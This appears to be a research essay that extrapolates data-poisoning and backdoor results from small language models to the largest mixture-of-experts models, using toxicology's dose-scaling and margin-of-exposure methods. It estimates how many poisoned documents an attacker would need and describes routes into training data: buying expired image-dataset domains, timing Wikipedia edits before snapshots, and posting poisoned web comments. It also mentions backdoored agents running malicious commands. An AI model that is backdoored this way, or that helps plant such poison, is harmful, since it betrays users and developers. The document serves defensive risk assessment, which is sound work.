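These models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, picks six out of 384 and adds one that works on every token. A mixture of experts therefore has a total number of parameters and a much smaller number that are active for any one token. The table adds models from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025), with the ratio to the largest poisoned model in brackets:

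| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest poisoned model | 13 billion | 13 billion | 0.26 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (31) | 13 billion (1) | 17 trillion (65) |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion (53) | 33 billion (2.5) | 8.5 trillion (33) |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (77) | 32 billion (2.5) | 15.5 trillion (60) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (22) | 13 billion (1) | 32 trillion (123) |
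| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (123) | 49 billion (3.8) | 33 trillion (127) |

Kimi K2's successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its developer, Kimi (2026), which is 215 times as many as the largest poisoned model has. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number of active parameters in K3 at 104 billion, or 8 times as many as that poisoned model has.

If the effect of poisoning depends on active parameters, the gap in model size is small and the larger gap is in the amount of data. If it depends on total parameters, both gaps are around a hundredfold for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so their results can't show which parameter count matters.

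The largest dataset in the experiments was 43 times the size of the smallest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training dataset is 127 times the size of the largest. On a logarithmic scale, the extrapolation covers a wider range than the data.

### What changes besides size

The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 0.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens, which is over 5,000 tokens per parameter. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 40 tokens per parameter.

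The largest models are also trained with much larger batches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hold up to 94.4 million tokens, about 45 times as many as Pythia's. Each training step averages over the batch, so a single poisoned document contributes much less to the update. Developers may offset this with a higher learning rate, and many optimizers rescale each update, so the effect on the dose could range from negligible to large. The pretraining experiments don't isolate the effect of batch size.

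Filtering removes some poison before training starts. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated web pages, which might catch hundreds of near-copies posted by an attacker. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which Graf and colleagues tested on pages containing four kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the rewritten documents, repeated prompts in 1.0%, the trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%, and claims that one company is better than another in 65.3%. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents to get 250 through. The stated rules that worked best for Hu and colleagues are ordinary prose, so they might survive rewriting better than gibberish, though an odd-looking trigger might not.

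Many developers now add mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen data, between pretraining and fine-tuning. K2-Horizon's smallest model trains on about 0.6 trillion tokens in this stage, more than twice the entire dataset of the largest poisoned model. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently through mid-training.

The final stages of training are also longer. DeepSeek fine-tunes separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, applies reinforcement learning to them, and then trains one model to imitate them all. A backdoor may survive these stages because every specialist starts from the same pretrained model and could inherit it. But the stages add a lot of training in which the trigger probably never appears, and the small-model experiments suggest that some backdoors would fade.

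Larger batches, filtering and later training probably raise the dose an attacker needs, while a larger model may lower it. The combined effect of these differences can't be calculated from the separate experiments.

### How toxicologists cross a gap like this

Toxicologists routinely extrapolate over a larger ratio than the 127-fold gap in data, since a person weighs about 280 times as much as a rat. They start by scaling the dose with the power of body weight introduced earlier, usually 3/4. That exponent has a physical basis in metabolic rate, which rises roughly as the 3/4 power of weight from mice to elephants, so large animals tend to clear chemicals more slowly per kilogram. Toxicologists can also check the rule against drugs that doctors have given to both animals and people.

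The counterpart for poisoning is the exponent b, which describes how the required number of poisoned documents grows with the dataset. All the evidence for b comes from smaller models. No published experiment has measured the same poison in both a small model and one of the largest, so b has not been checked at the largest scale.

The second tool is the uncertainty factor. Regulators typically divide a dose from an animal study by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. They may add further factors if the study was short, found no harmless dose or left out important kinds of harm. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954. It was a rough judgment, although later comparisons of many chemicals give it some support.

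Each uncertainty factor has a counterpart in model poisoning. Architectures differ as species do, and training runs vary as people do. A test at the end of pretraining is like a short study, because it stops before the later stages that might remove the backdoor. But there is no basis for setting each factor at 10, because nobody has compared enough poisons across enough models to know whether the right number is 2 or 200. Applying two factors of 10 to 250 documents would give a limit of 2.5, which no filter could enforce. Uncertainty factors also only lower the estimated dose, while some of the differences above probably raise the dose needed.

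Toxicologists drop these defaults when they understand how a chemical works. Limonene, a component of citrus oil, causes kidney tumors in male rats by binding to a protein that builds up in their kidneys. People don't make that protein in significant amounts, so in 1991 the EPA concluded that tumors of this kind are not relevant to human risk, which a scaling formula could not have shown.

Mechanism is the most useful of the three tools for extrapolating poisoning results as well. Clean text doesn't contradict a novel trigger, however much of it there is, whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts. This is a better reason to expect a nearly constant count at 33 trillion tokens than the curve through four model sizes. The argument is weaker for ordinary beliefs, which clean text does contradict. It also doesn't account for batch size or forgetting, either of which could raise the count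 in a long training run.

### What a formula does outside its range

The Llama equation from earlier, ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) for n examples of which β are poisoned, shows how little a good fit can tell us about distant values. Solving for the dose that gives an ASR of 10% gives

β = ln(ln n / 2.15) / 0.151.

The required dose rises from about 8 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 to only 17 for a dataset of a trillion. It grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size.

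The experiments stopped at 100,000 examples, and other formulas agree with the equation up to there. A power law that passes through its values at 1,000 and 100,000 has an exponent of 0.08. At 10,000 examples the two differ by less than half a poisoned example, which no experiment would detect. A slightly larger exponent is also possible. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size, which leaves room for the dose to grow by a factor of 1.8, or an exponent of 0.13. The table compares these with a constant share:

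| Assumption | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1 trillion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama equation | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Power law, exponent 0.08 | 8 | 11 | 40 |
| Power law, exponent 0.13 | 8 | 14 | 109 |
| Constant share | 8 | 773 | 7.7 billion |

The data rule out a constant share, which is an important result. They can't distinguish 17 from 109.

The equation's slow growth partly reflects an untested assumption. With no poison, the equation gives an ASR of 0.86/n, so a clean model trained on a thousand times more data would be a thousand times less likely to misbehave. There is no reason to expect this, and the usual tests can't measure rates that low. Souly and colleagues caution that adding or removing a few data points can produce a different equation, and their Pythia equation doesn't contain n at all.

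The next table shows the same extrapolation for gibberish in pretraining, starting from the doses that worked. The second column starts from 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model. The third column starts from 250 documents in 24 billion tokens and is for a model with 600 million parameters, trained on as much text as K2-Horizon's smallest model.

| Assumption | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (33 trillion tokens) | 600-million-parameter model (5 trillion tokens) |
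|---|---|---|
| Constant count | 250 | 250 |
| Fastest growth the experiments allow | about 800 (b = 0.24) | about 8,500 (b = 0.66) |
| Constant share | about 32,000 | about 52,000 |

The prediction is less certain for the small model than for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly continues that pattern, with about 21 tokens per total parameter. The small model departs far from it, and the only evidence on the effect of such a departure is a fourfold change in data. If only active parameters count as size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also departs from the pattern, and a power law in both size and data could put its dose at up to about 1,900 documents while remaining consistent with all the results.

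Training a 600-million-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens could fix the weaker column. By the 6ND rule, this would take slightly less computing than one of the 13-billion-parameter runs, and Souly and colleagues trained nine of those. If 250 documents still worked and 100 still failed, the limit on b for a model of fixed size would fall from 0.66 to about 0.14.

### From hazard to exposure

These doses describe the hazard, meaning what the poison could do if it got into the training data. A risk assessor also needs to know the exposure, meaning how much poison is likely to get in.

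The first careful estimates came from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what people download from it. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images for $60. They bought a few addresses, served no images, and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a private copy of one dataset, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

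They also studied Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, so an edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it permanently. They estimated from past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below those figures.

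This is now a historical baseline. Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the image datasets now come with checksums that reveal altered files. Carlini and colleagues also found no sign that anyone had already used the expired-address attack on the two datasets they checked.

The Wikipedia estimate also shows why it matters whether the dose is measured as a number of documents or as a share of the corpus. If English Wikipedia has around seven million articles, 6.5% of it would be hundreds of thousands of articles, far more than 250. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, so the same articles would be about 0.004% of the documents, which could look reassuringly small.

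Graf and colleagues asked about the rest of the web, where an outsider can often add text to a page through its comment section. They multiplied three probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A crawled page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

For the second and third steps, they replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Having a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds didn't significantly help them get past the filters.

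Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on how the attacker places the poison as on how much effort they spend. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in the crawled data. Browsers load advertisements separately from the page, so poison placed in them would not reach the training data.

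The 0.13% estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that every site with comments would accept the attacker's comment, though only 23% of the pages with comments had a form that didn't require an account. It also ignores spam filters and moderators. But it counts attempts on pages with no comments, which a sensible attacker would skip. The estimate also depends on one developer's filters, and the largest companies keep theirs private.

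The 0.13% figure is also hard to combine with the 250-document figure because the comments were much shorter than the gibberish documents, averaging 37.5 words (around 50 tokens) compared with 1,680 tokens. If the dose depends on the number of poisoned tokens, 250 comments are only about 1/34 of the dose that implanted gibberish. The comments were also fluent questions and answers, so their survival is weak evidence of how gibberish would fare.

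### A margin of exposure for one behavior

Toxicologists compare hazard with exposure by dividing one by the other:

margin of exposure = point of departure / likely exposure.

If a chemical's BMDL is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day and people take in 0.001 mg per kilogram a day, the margin is 10,000. The European Food Safety Authority considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA. A small margin is a reason to act on that substance first, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm.

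The preference for one company over another is the best behavior to try, because Graf and colleagues measured both its dose and its route into the data. Their 150-million-parameter model favored the attacker's company in 53.2% of comparisons when clean and 57.9% when poison made up 0.001% of its tokens. The extra risk is this 4.7-point rise divided by the 46.8% of comparisons in which the clean model did not favor the company. That gives 10%, the usual benchmark response. The dose was 0.001% of 6 billion tokens, which is 60,000 tokens, or about 1,200 comments.

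The exposure depends on how many pages the attacker tries:

| Pages attempted | Comments in the training data | Poisoned tokens | Margin of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 650 | 92 |
| 100,000 | 130 | 6,500 | 9 |
| 1 million | 1,300 | 65,000 | 0.9 |

These margins look alarmingly small, but they rest on a chain of assumptions:

- The 60,000 tokens would have the same effect in a model thousands of times larger. The results up to 1.3 billion parameters are roughly consistent with this.
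- The figure is close to the true benchmark dose. It is one measured point with no lower confidence limit, so a proper BMDL would be lower.
- The developer uses filters like Dolma 3's and keeps every page that passes. Training on a tenth of those pages would make the margins ten times larger, while repeating the data would make them smaller.
- The developer doesn't rewrite the pages. Rewriting would remove about a third of the claims and raise the margins by half.
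- Every attempted comment appears on the page and stays there until the crawl.
- Users meet the model as it was at the end of pretraining.

The last assumption is false for nearly all users, and dropping it changes the answer more than dropping any of the others. After fine-tuning on clean data, the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters never reached 10% extra risk, even when 0.1% of their pretraining data was poisoned (52 million tokens for the larger model). With 100,000 attempted pages, the margin would then be at least 8,000 instead of 9.

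The number of attempts is also invented. Food authorities can measure a chemical in what people eat, but no one has surveyed how much deliberate poison is on the web. A developer could start such a survey by comparing successive crawls of the same pages and looking for new comments that repeat a claim across unrelated sites. Graf and colleagues suggest this comparison as a defense.

### Which claims about the largest models hold up?

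In the table below, a claim is "supported" if experiments test it fairly directly, "plausible" if smaller experiments point toward it and there is a reason to expect the pattern to continue, and "unsupported" if it has no such evidence or the evidence goes against it.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can get text into pretraining data taken from the web | Supported | Graf and colleagues followed comments through a real developer's tools, though the rate will vary between developers |
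| A simple backdoor requires a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1% | Unsupported | A share about 600 times smaller worked in the 13-billion-parameter model |
| A few hundred to a few thousand documents could implant gibberish by the end of pretraining | Plausible | The count was nearly constant over a 43-fold range of data, and clean text doesn't contradict the trigger, but larger batches and mixtures of experts are untested |
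| 250 documents are enough for a model of any size | Unsupported | The experiments allow higher numbers, especially for small models with very long training |
| A backdoor from a few hundred documents would survive in a released model | Unsupported | Souly and colleagues did not put the gibberish models through realistic later training |
| With the same poison, a larger agent would run a malicious command more often | Plausible | The rate rose with each increase in size up to 4 billion parameters, but only one study has tested this |
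| Poisoned comments would make a released model favor a company | Unsupported | Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, particularly in the larger models |

Hu and colleagues go further on the malicious command, expecting the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs because the success rate showed no sign of leveling off. But at the 0.1% poisoning rate of their main runs, an attacker would have to supply 33 billion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or about 165 million documents of the length they used. The claim is plausible only for a fixed number of documents, and in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data their 500,000 would be mixed with about 330 times as much clean text as in those runs.

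Developers of the largest models could test several of these claims in a training run they already plan to do, by adding documents that teach harmless habits, such as switching to German after a made-up phrase. With 20 phrases at doses from 25 to 2,000 documents, they could measure a dose-response curve in one model, then measure it again after each later stage of training. The curve would come from a single training run, so it wouldn't show how much runs differ, but it would be the first measurement on a model of that size.
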